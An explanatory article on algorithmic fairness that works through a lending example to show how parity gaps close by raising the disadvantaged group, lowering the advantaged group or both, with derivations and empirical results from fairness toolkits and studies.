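# Closing gaps between groups in automated decisions: raising the disadvantaged group or lowering the advantaged group

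## What a fairness objective asks for, and three ways to satisfy it

Banks, employers and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a follow-up scan. These models often produce better results for one group than for another. A lending model may approve men more often than women, and a screening model may miss more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Algorithmic fairness is the field that measures such differences and looks for ways to reduce them. One of its main tools is the fairness objective, an instruction to a decision system to shrink the gap between two groups on a chosen measure. The gap can shrink because the lower number rises, the higher number falls, or both move, and these changes affect people in very different ways.

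### From a score to a decision

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "reject". It usually works in two steps, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. A model first turns what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income and credit history, into a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender then picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it.

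The best approval threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs the lender. If a default costs as much as turning away a good customer, the lender should approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay. Defaults usually cost more, so the threshold should be higher. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses American credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, as a case study. Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, and about 82% of people with that score did not default on any account. If a lender breaks even at that score, a default costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

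Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. Group A has 600 applicants and the lender approves 360 of them. Group B has 400 applicants and the lender approves 120. The positive rate, or selection rate, is the share of a group that receives the positive decision, so it is 60% for A and 30% for B. On this measure, A is the advantaged group and B is the disadvantaged group, and the parity gap between them is 30 percentage points. The lender can produce this gap even if it applies the same score threshold to everyone, because one group's scores may run lower than the other's.

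The positive rate covers everyone in a group, whereas recall, or the true positive rate, covers only the people who have the property the system is looking for. In lending, recall is the share approved among applicants who would repay. Suppose that among the 1,000 applicants, 400 people in group A and 200 in group B would repay, and the lender approves 320 and 100 of them. Recall is then 80% in A and 50% in B. A real lender would struggle to produce these figures, because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Lowering a group's threshold raises its recall, but it also lets in more people who will default.

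Demographic parity requires groups to have equal positive rates, and equal opportunity requires them to have equal recall. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity because they saw two faults in demographic parity. A lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, as long as the approval rates matched. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect system. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 400 of the 600 applicants in A and 200 of the 400 in B, which is 67% against 50%, and would fail by 17 points while making no mistakes. Its recall would be 100% in both groups, so it would satisfy equal opportunity. Equal opportunity also reduced profit less in a simulation on about 300,000 American credit scores, where the lender kept 92.8% of its maximum profit, compared with 69.8% under demographic parity.

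Equal opportunity has its own weakness, because it relies on the record of who "would repay" being accurate. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a widely used open-source fairness toolkit, warns that recorded outcomes may be of little use if they carry past bias, and suggests demographic parity for data with known biases.

### Measuring a gap, penalising it and forbidding it

Researchers usually boil a comparison between two groups down to one number. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, give the standard formulas, which for the two measures above are:

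- demographic parity gap = | positive rate of A − positive rate of B |
- equal opportunity gap = | recall of A − recall of B |

For the lender these come to |0.60 − 0.30| = 0.30 and |0.80 − 0.50| = 0.30. The difference doesn't show how high the two rates are, and because the bars make any negative result positive, it doesn't show which group had the higher rate. Some tools divide the rates instead, so parity is a ratio of 1 rather than a difference of 0, but the ratio doesn't show how high the rates are either.

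The mildest of several uses for such a number is diagnosis. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), who are among the sharpest critics of parity measures, still regard them as helpful for this purpose, as a warning that a system treats groups differently and may be harming them. A gap of 30 points is a reason to look for the cause, but it doesn't commit anybody to a particular repair.

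A developer can also build the gap into training. Training a model means searching for the version with the lowest loss, a number that sums up the cost of its errors. A fairness penalty is a term added to this objective that grows with the parity gap. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, write the combined objective for a lender as

(1 − λ) × loss + λ × unfairness

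where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With the absolute gap in positive rates as the unfairness term, this is a penalty for departing from demographic parity. Say that one version of a model has a loss of 0.20 and a gap of 0.30, and another has a loss of 0.24 and no gap. At λ = 0.1 the first version totals 0.210 and the second 0.216, so training keeps the first, gap and all. At λ = 0.2 the totals are 0.220 and 0.192 and the second wins. A penalty therefore puts a price on the gap, and whether the gap survives depends on the price.

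The strictest option is a constraint, where the developer minimises the loss only among models whose gap does not exceed a cap. A cap of zero allows no gap. The lender can still meet a looser cap by either raising B's rate or lowering A's. To bring the gap down to ten points, it can raise B's rate from 30% to 50%, which means 80 more loans, or cut A's from 60% to 40%, which means 120 fewer.

In practice, the distinction between measuring and enforcing is less clear. A team that trains twenty models with no penalty and then deploys the one with the smallest acceptable gap has still enforced the measure when selecting a model. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

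### Three ways to reach a gap of zero

Suppose the lender has to satisfy demographic parity exactly. Here are three ways to do it.

| | Approvals in A (of 600) | Approvals in B (of 400) | Total approvals | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 360 (60%) | 120 (30%) | 480 | 30 points |
| B rises to A's rate | 360 (60%) | 240 (60%) | 600 | 0 |
| A falls to B's rate | 180 (30%) | 120 (30%) | 300 | 0 |
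| Both meet in between | 288 (48%) | 192 (48%) | 480 | 0 |

In the first solution, 120 more people in group B get a loan and nobody in A loses one. In the second, 180 people in A lose a loan and the number of approvals in B does not change. In the third, approvals fall by 72 in A and rise by 72 in B, so the lender makes as many loans as before. All three have a gap of zero, so anyone who judges them by the gap alone must call them equally fair.

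The first is levelling up, which closes the gap by improving the disadvantaged group's outcomes and leaving the advantaged group's unchanged. The second is pure levelling down, which closes the gap by worsening the advantaged group's outcomes without benefiting anyone in the disadvantaged group. The third is a two-way adjustment, which improves the disadvantaged group's outcomes and worsens the advantaged group's. A lender with a separate threshold for each group could do any of these by lowering B's threshold, raising A's, or doing some of both.

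These three solutions are examples of many, because any common approval rate closes the gap. At a rate r, the lender approves 600r people in A and 400r in B. Both groups get fewer loans than at the start if the rate is 20%, and more if it is 80%. Mittelstadt and colleagues call group fairness measures "underspecified" for this reason, since a lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving everyone or no one. The 48% rate differs from the others only in that it was the approval rate for all 1,000 applicants at the start, so it is the one common rate that leaves the total number of approvals unchanged. *Reranking individuals* (2024), a study of how fairness methods reorder people within groups, lists the change in the overall selection rate among the side effects that users of these methods do not consider enough.

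The lender can also satisfy equal opportunity in three ways. It can raise recall in B to 80%, which gives loans to 60 more people who would repay. It can lower recall in A to 50%, which refuses 120 more people who would repay. Or it can bring both groups to 70%, which refuses 40 more people in A who would repay and gives loans to 40 more in B.

The three solutions usually make different numbers of errors, so accuracy can often decide between them, but not always. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which two corrected models have identical accuracy and parity scores, so the usual summary gives no basis for choosing between them. One reaches parity by rejecting a man whom the original model had accepted, the other by accepting a woman whom it had rejected. The first model accepts a third of all applicants and the second accepts two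 thirds.

The obvious remedy is to publish the gap and each group's rate before and after the change. Common practice is to report less than this. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, points out that an audit can correctly report that a gap has narrowed when the model has become worse for everyone, and that neither the gap nor the overall accuracy will show this.

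### Two senses of "levelling down"

Writers on fairness use "levelling down" in two senses. In the broad sense, it means any lowering of the advantaged group towards the disadvantaged one. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) uses the broad sense, defining the term as bringing better-performing groups down to the level of worse-performing ones. The paper is about a legal settlement over how Meta distributes advertisements. Meta could meet the settlement's targets by showing fewer opportunity ads overall, because the compliance metrics did not require the total to hold steady.

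In the narrow sense, the phrase covers only lowering that helps nobody. Chen and colleagues use it for cases where performance falls for all groups, and contrast it with "zero-sum" changes, in which one group gains as the other loses. Tomar also distinguishes between lowering the better-off group without helping the worse-off one and the more extreme case in which every group drops by a similar amount.

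The lender's move to 48% includes levelling down in the broad sense, because group A loses 72 approvals, but not in the narrow sense, because group B gains 72. So a report that some method "levels down" may mean that one group lost while the other gained, or that one group lost and the other gained nothing, and readers have to check which is meant.

Mittelstadt and colleagues start from a broad description but then limit their concern to losses with no causal link to anyone's gain. This test is harder to apply because it depends on what else the lender could have done. If the lender has money for exactly 480 loans, it can make the 72 new loans in B only by making 72 fewer in A. If money is not a constraint, it could have made those 72 loans and kept all 360 in A, for 552 approvals and a remaining gap of 12 points. The 72 refusals in A would then have served only to remove that gap.

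### Rates and welfare

The rates discussed so far count decisions and don't measure how well people's lives go. Valdrighi and colleagues note that a loan can pay for training that leads to a raise, or become a debt that the borrower can't afford. In their model, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it, so someone who is unlikely to repay may be better off being refused. Only 200 people in group B would repay, so if the lender raises B's approvals by 120, to 240, at least 40 of the 240 loans will end in default, and the extra approvals won't make all 120 additional borrowers better off.

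In cancer screening, a "positive" is a warning. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary check, so a ten-point fall in recall is much more serious than the same fall in a lender's approval rate.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the standard criteria as "a very confining definition of utility". Philosophers who object to levelling down usually mean utility or welfare, and their arguments apply to approval rates only where a higher rate leaves people better off. The measure itself can sometimes mislead. Valdrighi and colleagues describe conditions under which the number of wrongly refused applicants in a group falls after the lender tightens its threshold. This happens because the refusals damage people's ability to repay, and refusing someone who can't repay doesn't count as a mistake.

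## How a fairness penalty determines which group moves

A fairness penalty in a lender's training objective discourages a gap between groups but doesn't specify how to close it. Training usually moves both groups, raising the disadvantaged one and lowering the advantaged one. Two short derivations show why, first with the penalty alone and then with the lender's interest in avoiding mistakes added.

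### The penalty on its own

Most models learn by gradient descent, which works in small steps. At each step the software calculates, for each adjustable number in the model, how much the objective would change if that number rose slightly. These sensitivities make up the gradient. The software then moves every number a little in whichever direction lowers the objective.

This method cannot use approvals and refusals, because a tiny change in a score usually changes no decision. Developers therefore tend to penalise the gap between the groups' average scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, list the absolute gap in average scores as the usual penalty for demographic parity, while *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the squared gap between average raw outputs.

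Suppose that each applicant's score is the probability that the lender approves them. A group's average score is then its expected positive rate. Write rA and rB for the two averages and nA and nB for the group sizes, so that the squared penalty is (rA − rB)². Raising one A applicant's score by some amount raises rA by only 1/nA of that amount, which gives these sensitivities:

- for each score in A: 2(rA − rB)/nA
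- for each score in B: −2(rA − rB)/nB

Gradient descent moves each score in the direction opposite to the sign of the penalty's sensitivity to that score, so while A has the higher rate, every A score falls and every B score rises. In the example with 600 applicants in A at 60% and 400 in B at 30%, the sensitivities are 0.6/600 = 0.0010 for each A score and −0.6/400 = −0.0015 for each B score. Scores in B move further because B is smaller, so each person makes up a larger share of the group.

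A loses exactly as many expected approvals as B gains, since 600 × 0.0010 and 400 × 0.0015 both equal 0.6. Group size always cancels in this way, so the lender keeps its 480 expected approvals at every step and the groups can only meet at 48%. If the software multiplies the gradient by 100 at each step, A's rate falls from 60% to 50% and then 48.3%, while B's rises from 30% to 45% and then 47.5%, and both settle at 48%. Penalizing the absolute gap divides the change between the groups in the same proportion and also leads to 48%.

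This calculation ignores, among other things, that scores must stay between 0 and 1. Many models keep them in that range with a function that flattens towards both ends, so a score near 0.5 moves more easily than one near 0 or 1. If everyone in A starts at 0.6 and everyone in B at 0.3, the A scores move slightly more easily and the groups meet at about 47%.

Average scores can also mislead once the lender applies a threshold. If everyone in a group scores 0.48, nobody gets a loan at a threshold of 0.5. If half score 0.90 and half score 0.06, the average is still 0.48, but half get a loan. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) warns that shrinking a penalty on average scores doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in decisions.

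A real model also scores every applicant with the same parameters, so a change that lowers one person's score lowers the scores of similar people in both groups. This matters most when the model can't distinguish between the groups, a case discussed below.

The largest omission is accuracy, though adding it needn't shift the meeting point. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) restates an earlier theorem about models that know each person's group, minimise squared error and must give both groups the same distribution of scores. The best such model gives the median applicant in either group a score of 0.6 times A's median plus 0.4 times B's, and the same weights apply at every other rank. Groups of these sizes that average 0.60 and 0.30 without the constraint both average 0.48 with it.

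### Adding accuracy

The calculation is different for a lender that makes yes-or-no decisions. Let the score p now be an applicant's probability of repaying, and assume the scores are calibrated, so that in each group 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay. Approving an applicant is worth p − c to the lender, where c is the break-even threshold. With no fairness requirement, the lender approves everyone who scores above c.

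Now require equal positive rates and allow a separate threshold for each group, tA and tB. Suppose the lender has found the best pair, and consider raising both groups' positive rates by one percentage point, which preserves parity. The lender approves 0.01 × nA more people in A, all with scores close to tA, and 0.01 × nB more in B, all close to tB. The change in value is

0.01 × nA × (tA − c) + 0.01 × nB × (tB − c)

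If this were positive, the lender should raise both rates, and if it were negative, it should lower them. At the best pair it must be zero, so nA(tA − c) = nB(c − tB). Call this shared quantity m. Then

- tA = c + m/nA
- tB = c − m/nB

If a single threshold gives equal rates, m is zero and nothing changes. If A has the higher rate at the single threshold, m must be positive, because a negative value would widen the gap. A's threshold then rises and B's falls. Both groups therefore move whenever a single threshold gives unequal rates.

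With c = 0.5 and m = 24, A's threshold is 0.54 and B's is 0.44. The quantity m is the lender's loss per unit of narrowing the gap, and at the best solution it is the same for both groups. Lowering A's approval rate by one more percentage point means refusing six people at a loss of 0.04 each, and raising B's by one point means approving four people at a loss of 0.06 each, so either change loses 0.24. If one change lost less, the lender would do more of it until the losses matched.

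*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives the same thresholds within a more general theory. It also covers equal opportunity, where the shift depends on how many people in each group would repay. If 400 people in A and 200 in B would repay, raising A's threshold from 0.5 to 0.526 means lowering B's to 0.455.

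These results for constraints also hold for penalties. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates a lemma by Menon and Williamson that a cap on the gap is equivalent to a penalty with a suitable weight. With a penalty on the absolute gap, m rises until it equals the penalty's weight or the gap closes, whichever happens first.

### Why uncertain cases in both groups are the cheapest to change

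Suppose wrongly approving an applicant and wrongly refusing one count as equally bad. Approving someone with a 51% chance of repaying produces 0.49 expected mistakes and refusing them produces 0.51, so reversing an approval adds 0.02. Reversing an approval for someone with a 95% chance adds 0.90, as much as 45 reversals at 51%. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that reversing the least certain decisions can change a fairness measure substantially while barely affecting accuracy.

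Both groups have such cases. A lender that only raises B's rate soon uses up the cheap ones there and has to approve people who are less and less likely to repay, while cheap cases remain untouched in A. Take a gap of ten percentage points, and suppose that near the threshold 1% of each group falls in every score band 0.01 wide. The costs are then:

| How the ten-point gap closes | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Newly refused in A | Newly approved in B | Extra expected mistakes |
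|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups move | 0.54 | 0.44 | 24 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Only B rises | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Only A falls | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60 | 0 | 6.0 |

Levelling up produces 1.6 more mistakes among 1,000 applicants than the two-way adjustment. Training that maximises accuracy will still produce the two-way adjustment, because accuracy is its only criterion. Whether such a small difference should determine who gets a loan is a moral question.

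The number of people who lose approval equals the number who gain it here only because the two groups have the same density of applicants near the threshold. If A's density there were twice B's, the optimal solution would be to refuse about 34 more people in A and approve only 17 more in B. Total approvals would fall, unlike in the first derivation.

Closing the last part of a gap also adds the most mistakes. In the two-way solution above, closing the first five points adds 0.6 expected mistakes and closing the other five adds 1.8. Zeng and colleagues prove more generally that, for measures such as demographic parity and equal opportunity, each further reduction of the same size lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

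With very few people, the same logic can move only one group. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (Finocchiaro, 2023) examines populations of two, with one person from each group, and shows that a penalty on the gap changes the best decisions in some of them but not others. Suppose applicant A has a 55% chance of repaying a loan and applicant B has a 20% chance. Maximizing accuracy alone means approving A and refusing B. Refusing both adds 0.1 expected mistakes and approving both adds 0.6, so a heavy enough penalty takes the loan away from A and gives nothing to B. If the chances are instead 80% and 45%, approving both adds 0.1 and refusing both adds 0.6, so the same penalty gives B a loan. The direction depends on which applicant is closer to the 50% threshold.

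### What Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) were the first to prove that separate thresholds are optimal under parity. They studied pretrial detention, where a positive decision means jail, so the group with the higher positive rate is worse off.

They valued each detention at the defendant's probability of committing a violent crime if released, minus a fixed cost c. With no fairness requirement, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c, whatever their race. The best rule that satisfies demographic parity detains everyone whose risk is above a threshold that depends only on their group. Parity means detaining the same share of each group, and for any given share, detaining the riskiest people in each group prevents the most crime. As the share grows, the additional detainees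 are less risky, so exactly one share is best. Requiring equal detention rates among people who would not reoffend also leads to one threshold per group, but the thresholds differ from those under parity.

The theorem assumes that the risk estimates are correct, that the decision-maker can tell each person's group from the available information, and that risks spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 without clumping at any value.

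Mittelstadt and colleagues cite this theorem as proof that the optimal strategy holds back the advantaged group while helping the disadvantaged one. The theorem alone doesn't quite prove this, because it gives the form of the rule but not the size or direction of each shift. The missing step is an observation elsewhere in the 2017 paper that, at the best detention rate, the marginal person detained has a probability c of reoffending. Under parity, marginal detainees come from each group in proportion to its size, so the size-weighted average of the thresholds must equal c, and the thresholds can't both be above c or both below it. The lender's thresholds satisfy the same condition, since 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.50.

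Corbett-Davies and colleagues also applied their rules to records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, setting the thresholds so that each rule detained 30% of defendants overall. A single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Parity at the same total means detaining 30% of each group, which requires releasing some black defendants whom the single threshold would detain and detaining some white defendants whom it would release. The researchers estimated that 17% of the people detained under parity would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released, and that violent crime by released defendants would be 9% higher than under the single threshold. The fixed total determined which way each group's detention rate moved, because the rule could detain fewer black defendants only by detaining more white ones.

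### Small changes that reverse the direction

A developer can direct a fairness penalty's whole adjustment to one group by changing a single term in the code. Common training software includes an operation, usually called stop-gradient or detach, that treats a number as a constant when calculating the gradient. If the developer applies it to one group's rate, the penalty pushes only on the other group's rate. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the operation inside a fairness penalty for a different purpose, to freeze a cut-off that determines which gaps count.

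If the software treats rA as a constant in (rA − rB)², the sensitivity for every A score becomes zero. B's scores still rise, so the penalty levels up, and if scores are free to move, B's rate climbs from 30% to 60%. If the software treats rB as a constant instead, the penalty levels down, and A's rate falls from 60% to 30%. For any given model, both versions give the same penalty value as the ordinary one, so a log of penalty values wouldn't show which version the developer had used.

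Freezing group A's rate stops the penalty from moving A, but A's rate can still change. The accuracy term still acts on A, and shared parameters can raise A's scores along with B's. The effect of freezing also disappears if the developer later chooses among several finished models by their accuracy and gap, since that comparison again favours adjusting both groups.

Another way to avoid pushing A's rate down is to leave it out of the penalty. Slack, Friedler and Givental (2019), in *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML*, use 1 − rB, where B is the protected group, and describe pushing the rate upward as their "value assumption". Because their penalty doesn't depend on the gap between the groups, it keeps pushing B's rate towards 100% even after parity. How far the rate rises depends on the weight of the penalty against accuracy. A minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach a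 set level, would stop pushing at that level.

A one-sided penalty doesn't protect A. Suppose the penalty is (rA − rB)² when A is ahead and zero otherwise. While A is ahead, it has the same value and gradient as the ordinary squared penalty, so A's rate falls, B's rises, and they meet at 48%. The two penalties differ only when B is ahead, because the one-sided penalty is then zero and leaves the gap unchanged.

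A penalty with neither the square nor the absolute value can push groups past equality. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model to identify patients whose kidneys are likely to fail. They penalise the signed difference between a reference group's recall and another group's recall, using predicted probabilities. That difference can go below zero, so the objective continues to reward the other group for pulling ahead. They note that with extremely large weights, the best solution gives everyone in the reference group a probability of 0 and everyone in the other groups a probability of 1. The weights therefore have to stay moderate, and the researchers choose them by trying random candidates and scoring each on accuracy and on the other groups' remaining shortfalls in recall. The score doesn't count any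 lead over the reference group, but the training penalty still pushes the reference group down.

The table applies each design to the lender's positive rates, with no accuracy term and scores free to move between 0 and 1.

| Penalty | Push on A | Push on B | Where the rates end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (rA − rB)² | Down | Up | Both at 48% |
| (rA − rB)², with rA frozen | None | Up | Both at 60% |
| (rA − rB)², with rB frozen | Down | None | Both at 30% |
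| (rA − rB)², only when A is ahead | Down | Up | Both at 48% |
| 1 − rB | None | Up | A at 60%, B at 100% |
| rA − rB, with its sign | Down | Up | A at 0%, B at 100% |

### Models that cannot tell the groups apart

So far the lender has been able to treat A and B differently. But the law often forbids a lender to use group membership in a decision, and sometimes the lender doesn't know which group an applicant belongs to. A flexible model can still estimate membership from the other information it has. Zeng and colleagues show that the best rule then sets each applicant's threshold according to q, the probability that someone with that record belongs to A.

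For the same m as before, the threshold rises linearly from 0.44 when q is 0 to 0.54 when q is 1. A member of B whose record looks 90% likely to come from A faces a threshold of 0.53, higher than the 0.50 that applied before the correction. A member of A whose record looks only 30% likely to come from A faces a threshold of 0.47. The correction can therefore hurt people in the disadvantaged group and help people in the advantaged group. Divol and Gaucher reach a similar result for scores and describe the outcome as an indirect form of the unequal treatment that the ban was meant to prevent.

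This helps less when the clues to group membership are weaker. If every applicant's q is close to 0.6, A's share of all applicants, the thresholds hardly differ and m has to be very large to close the gap. In simulations in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024), models without access to group membership lost sharply more accuracy as the permitted gap shrank, while the loss for models with access stayed fairly stable.

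A simple model may be unable to separate the groups, in which case changing its shared parameters moves both in the same direction. Suppose training can adjust only one weight, and lowering it by one unit cuts A's average score by two points and B's by one. The penalty can then narrow the gap only by lowering the weight. If A starts at 60% and B at 30%, lowering the weight by ten units brings them to 40% and 20%, and the gap closes only when both reach zero. If raising the weight by one unit instead adds one point to A's average and two to B's, the penalty raises the weight, and the groups meet at 90%. The gradient formula is the same in both cases, and the direction depends on which group's scores are more sensitive to the weight.

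Mittelstadt and colleagues consider this more worrying than ordinary levelling down, because a standard two-way adjustment at least makes the disadvantaged group better off. *Reranking individuals* likewise notes that a method can select fewer people from the protected group and still score better on fairness.

A lender that applies one score and one threshold to everyone can narrow the gap in approval rates only by raising or lowering the threshold. Suppose the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, with 60% of group A and 30% of group B above the threshold. Raising the threshold until A's approval rate falls to 20% reduces B's to about 5%. Lowering it until A's rate reaches 95% increases B's to about 81%. Either change roughly halves the gap, and only refusing everyone or approving everyone closes it completely.

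The lender's choice between those two extremes depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Of the 1,000 applicants, 600 would repay, so approving everyone leads to 400 defaults and refusing everyone leads to 600 wrong refusals. If both mistakes cost the same, a lender that must have parity approves everyone. If a default costs 4.6 times as much as a wrong refusal, as in the credit-score example, approving everyone costs as much as about 1,840 wrong refusals, so the lender reaches parity by refusing everyone.

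## What common methods did to each group

The derivations for the lender predict that a fairness method will usually raise the disadvantaged group and lower the advantaged one if the model can tell the groups apart. Researchers have tested this by measuring each group separately, with and without a method. The prediction mostly holds for tables of records, such as loan applications, but many methods made the model worse for both groups on photographs. In a 2025 audit, outside researchers found that Meta's system for distributing housing advertisements narrowed the gap but also reached fewer people.

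### Two standard toolkits

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code supplied with Fairlearn and with another widely used toolkit, IBM's AI Fairness 360.

The Fairlearn example uses the Adult data, about 45,000 census records, to train a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model is a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers trained it under three constraints in turn: equal positive rates, equal recall and equal true negative rates. The true negative rate is the share of people earning $50,000 or less whom the model classifies correctly.

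Each constraint raised one group's rate and lowered the other's. Men's positive rate and recall started higher than women's and fell, as did women's true negative rate, which started higher than men's. But a lower true negative rate means the model wrongly predicts a high income for more women, and if that prediction led to a loan, more women would get one. So a group can do worse on a measure while more of its members benefit.

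The researchers changed the example to let the tree use up to ten questions in a row instead of four, so that it could distinguish between the groups well enough to treat them differently. The four-question tree might not have moved the groups in opposite directions.

Some of the example code in AI Fairness 360 failed to narrow the gap even on its own training data. Mittelstadt and colleagues present one example that worked, which used reweighting to make records from under-represented groups count for more in training. It also raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. They identify the data as German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, in their text, but as Adult in the chart caption.

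### Image and text models

Russell, one of the three people who ran those examples, had earlier taken part in a larger test. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tried seven existing fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The models had to recognise 13 features, such as a smile or a hat. The two groups were people the dataset labels male and everyone else. For each method, the researchers trained a matching network without it as a baseline.

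All seven methods lowered accuracy in the group that already had the lower accuracy. Six also lowered it in the other group, and the seventh raised it there by 0.03 percentage points. Other researchers usually cite the paper for this result. Recall results varied more. The table shows the baseline percentage followed by the percentage with the method, both averaged over the 13 features.

| Method | Lower group's accuracy | Higher group's recall | Lower group's recall | Recall gap |
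|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs for each group | 89.5 → 88.9 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.0 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Weighting the training images | 89.5 → 89.1 | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Adding synthetic images | 90.1 → 89.9 | 73.9 → 70.4 | 61.3 → 61.3 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Predicting the group as well as the feature | 89.5 → 89.4 | 72.3 → 70.1 | 57.1 → 55.1 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| Adversarial training, which hides group membership from the model | 89.5 → 88.1 | 72.3 → 59.6 | 57.1 → 40.7 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
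| Squared penalty on the recall gap | 90.1 → 87.9 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup, which trains on blends of images from both groups | 91.4 → 86.4 | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 8.0 → 3.6 |

Separate outputs raised recall in both groups, while weighting raised it in the lower group and reduced it in the higher group. Adding synthetic images narrowed the gap only by levelling down, since recall fell by 3.5 points in the higher group and did not change in the lower group. The other four methods lowered recall by at least two points in both groups, and adversarial training also widened the gap.

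With the squared penalty, the lower group lost nine points of recall and the higher group lost nearly eighteen. This is the most surprising case, because gradient descent on that penalty should push the lower group up. The penalty has the same form as the lender's, (rA − rB)², but uses average scores among people who truly have the feature in place of positive rates.

Zietlow and colleagues explain this by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise (N) comes from inconsistent labels, bias (B) from a model too simple to fit the data, and variance (V) from mistakes that appear only on new cases. The gap in error between the two groups is then

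| (N + B + V for group A) − (N + B + V for group B) |

Suppose a simple model misclassifies 6% of group A and 10% of group B in training, and one percentage point more of each group on new people. The gap is four points in both cases, so a penalty on the training gap also acts on the gap for new people. A large image network can learn its training pictures almost perfectly, so noise and bias are close to zero for both groups and the whole gap comes from variance. If the network makes no mistakes in training and then misclassifies 7% of new pictures of group A and 11% of group B, a penalty calculated on the training pictures has no gap to correct.

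This explains why the penalty failed to help the lower group, but not why the gap shrank. To explain the smaller gap, Zietlow and colleagues point out that a model that guesses at random or always gives the same answer has equal recall in every group, so anything that damages a model can bring the groups closer together. They conjecture that the penalty may do this by adding noise to training. The argument covers only measures that a perfect model would satisfy, such as equal recall, so it doesn't extend to demographic parity.

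These tests date from 2022 and used ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, which are small by current standards, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for how today's image models would respond.

Methods do worse when they have to protect people on several attributes at once. Four yes-or-no attributes, such as sex and age bracket, divide a population into 16 groups, some with few people to learn from. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compared four fairness methods with an unconstrained model on CelebA, on tweets that might contain hate speech and on written answers that reveal a person's anxiety or skill with numbers. With one attribute on CelebA, the best method improved the worst-off group's result by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. With four attributes, only one method improved it, by 0.03.

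Some methods made results worse for both the best-off and worst-off groups. On CelebA, where the task was to detect smiles, the unconstrained model wrongly detected them in 8% of unsmiling faces in the best-off group and 36% in the worst-off group. FairGrad, which adjusts each group's weight during training, raised these false positive rates to 14% and 39%.

Maheshwari and colleagues found levelling down in most of their comparisons, but they defined it broadly. They counted a method if either the best-off or the worst-off group did worse than under the unconstrained model. On CelebA, for example, they counted INLP, which raised one group's rate from 8% to 9% and lowered the other's from 36% to 34%. Both changes are within the spread between repeated runs. On the anxiety data, three of the four methods failed, making both groups worse off and widening the gap.

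### Tabular data

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments on tables of records. They applied eight methods, three long-established and five recent, to 44 tasks built from four types of model and five datasets, which cover income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. In 32 of the tasks, a single attribute such as sex divides people into two groups. The researchers ran each method 20 times on each task and tested whether each group's rates had changed by more than chance would explain.

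Testing eight methods on 32 tasks gave 256 comparisons. The advantaged group's positive rate fell significantly in 133 of them and rose in 19. The disadvantaged group's positive rate rose in 164 and fell in 8. Recall also fell for the advantaged group in 130 comparisons and rose for the disadvantaged group in 142. All eight methods lowered the advantaged group's rates more often than they raised them, and did the reverse for the disadvantaged group.

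Chen and colleagues also counted the tasks in which each method had a large effect. The ranges below run from the method with the fewest such tasks to the method with the most.

| Large effect | Positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group gains | 37.5–84.4% of tasks | 21.9–87.5% of tasks |
| Advantaged group loses | 31.3–62.5% of tasks | 25.0–62.5% of tasks |

The researchers classified effects as "large" using Cliff's delta, a statistic that compares every run that used the method with every run that didn't. An effect is large if the rate moved in the same direction in at least about 71% of those pairs. Cliff's delta measures how consistent a change is, so even a shift of one or two points can count as large if the runs vary little.

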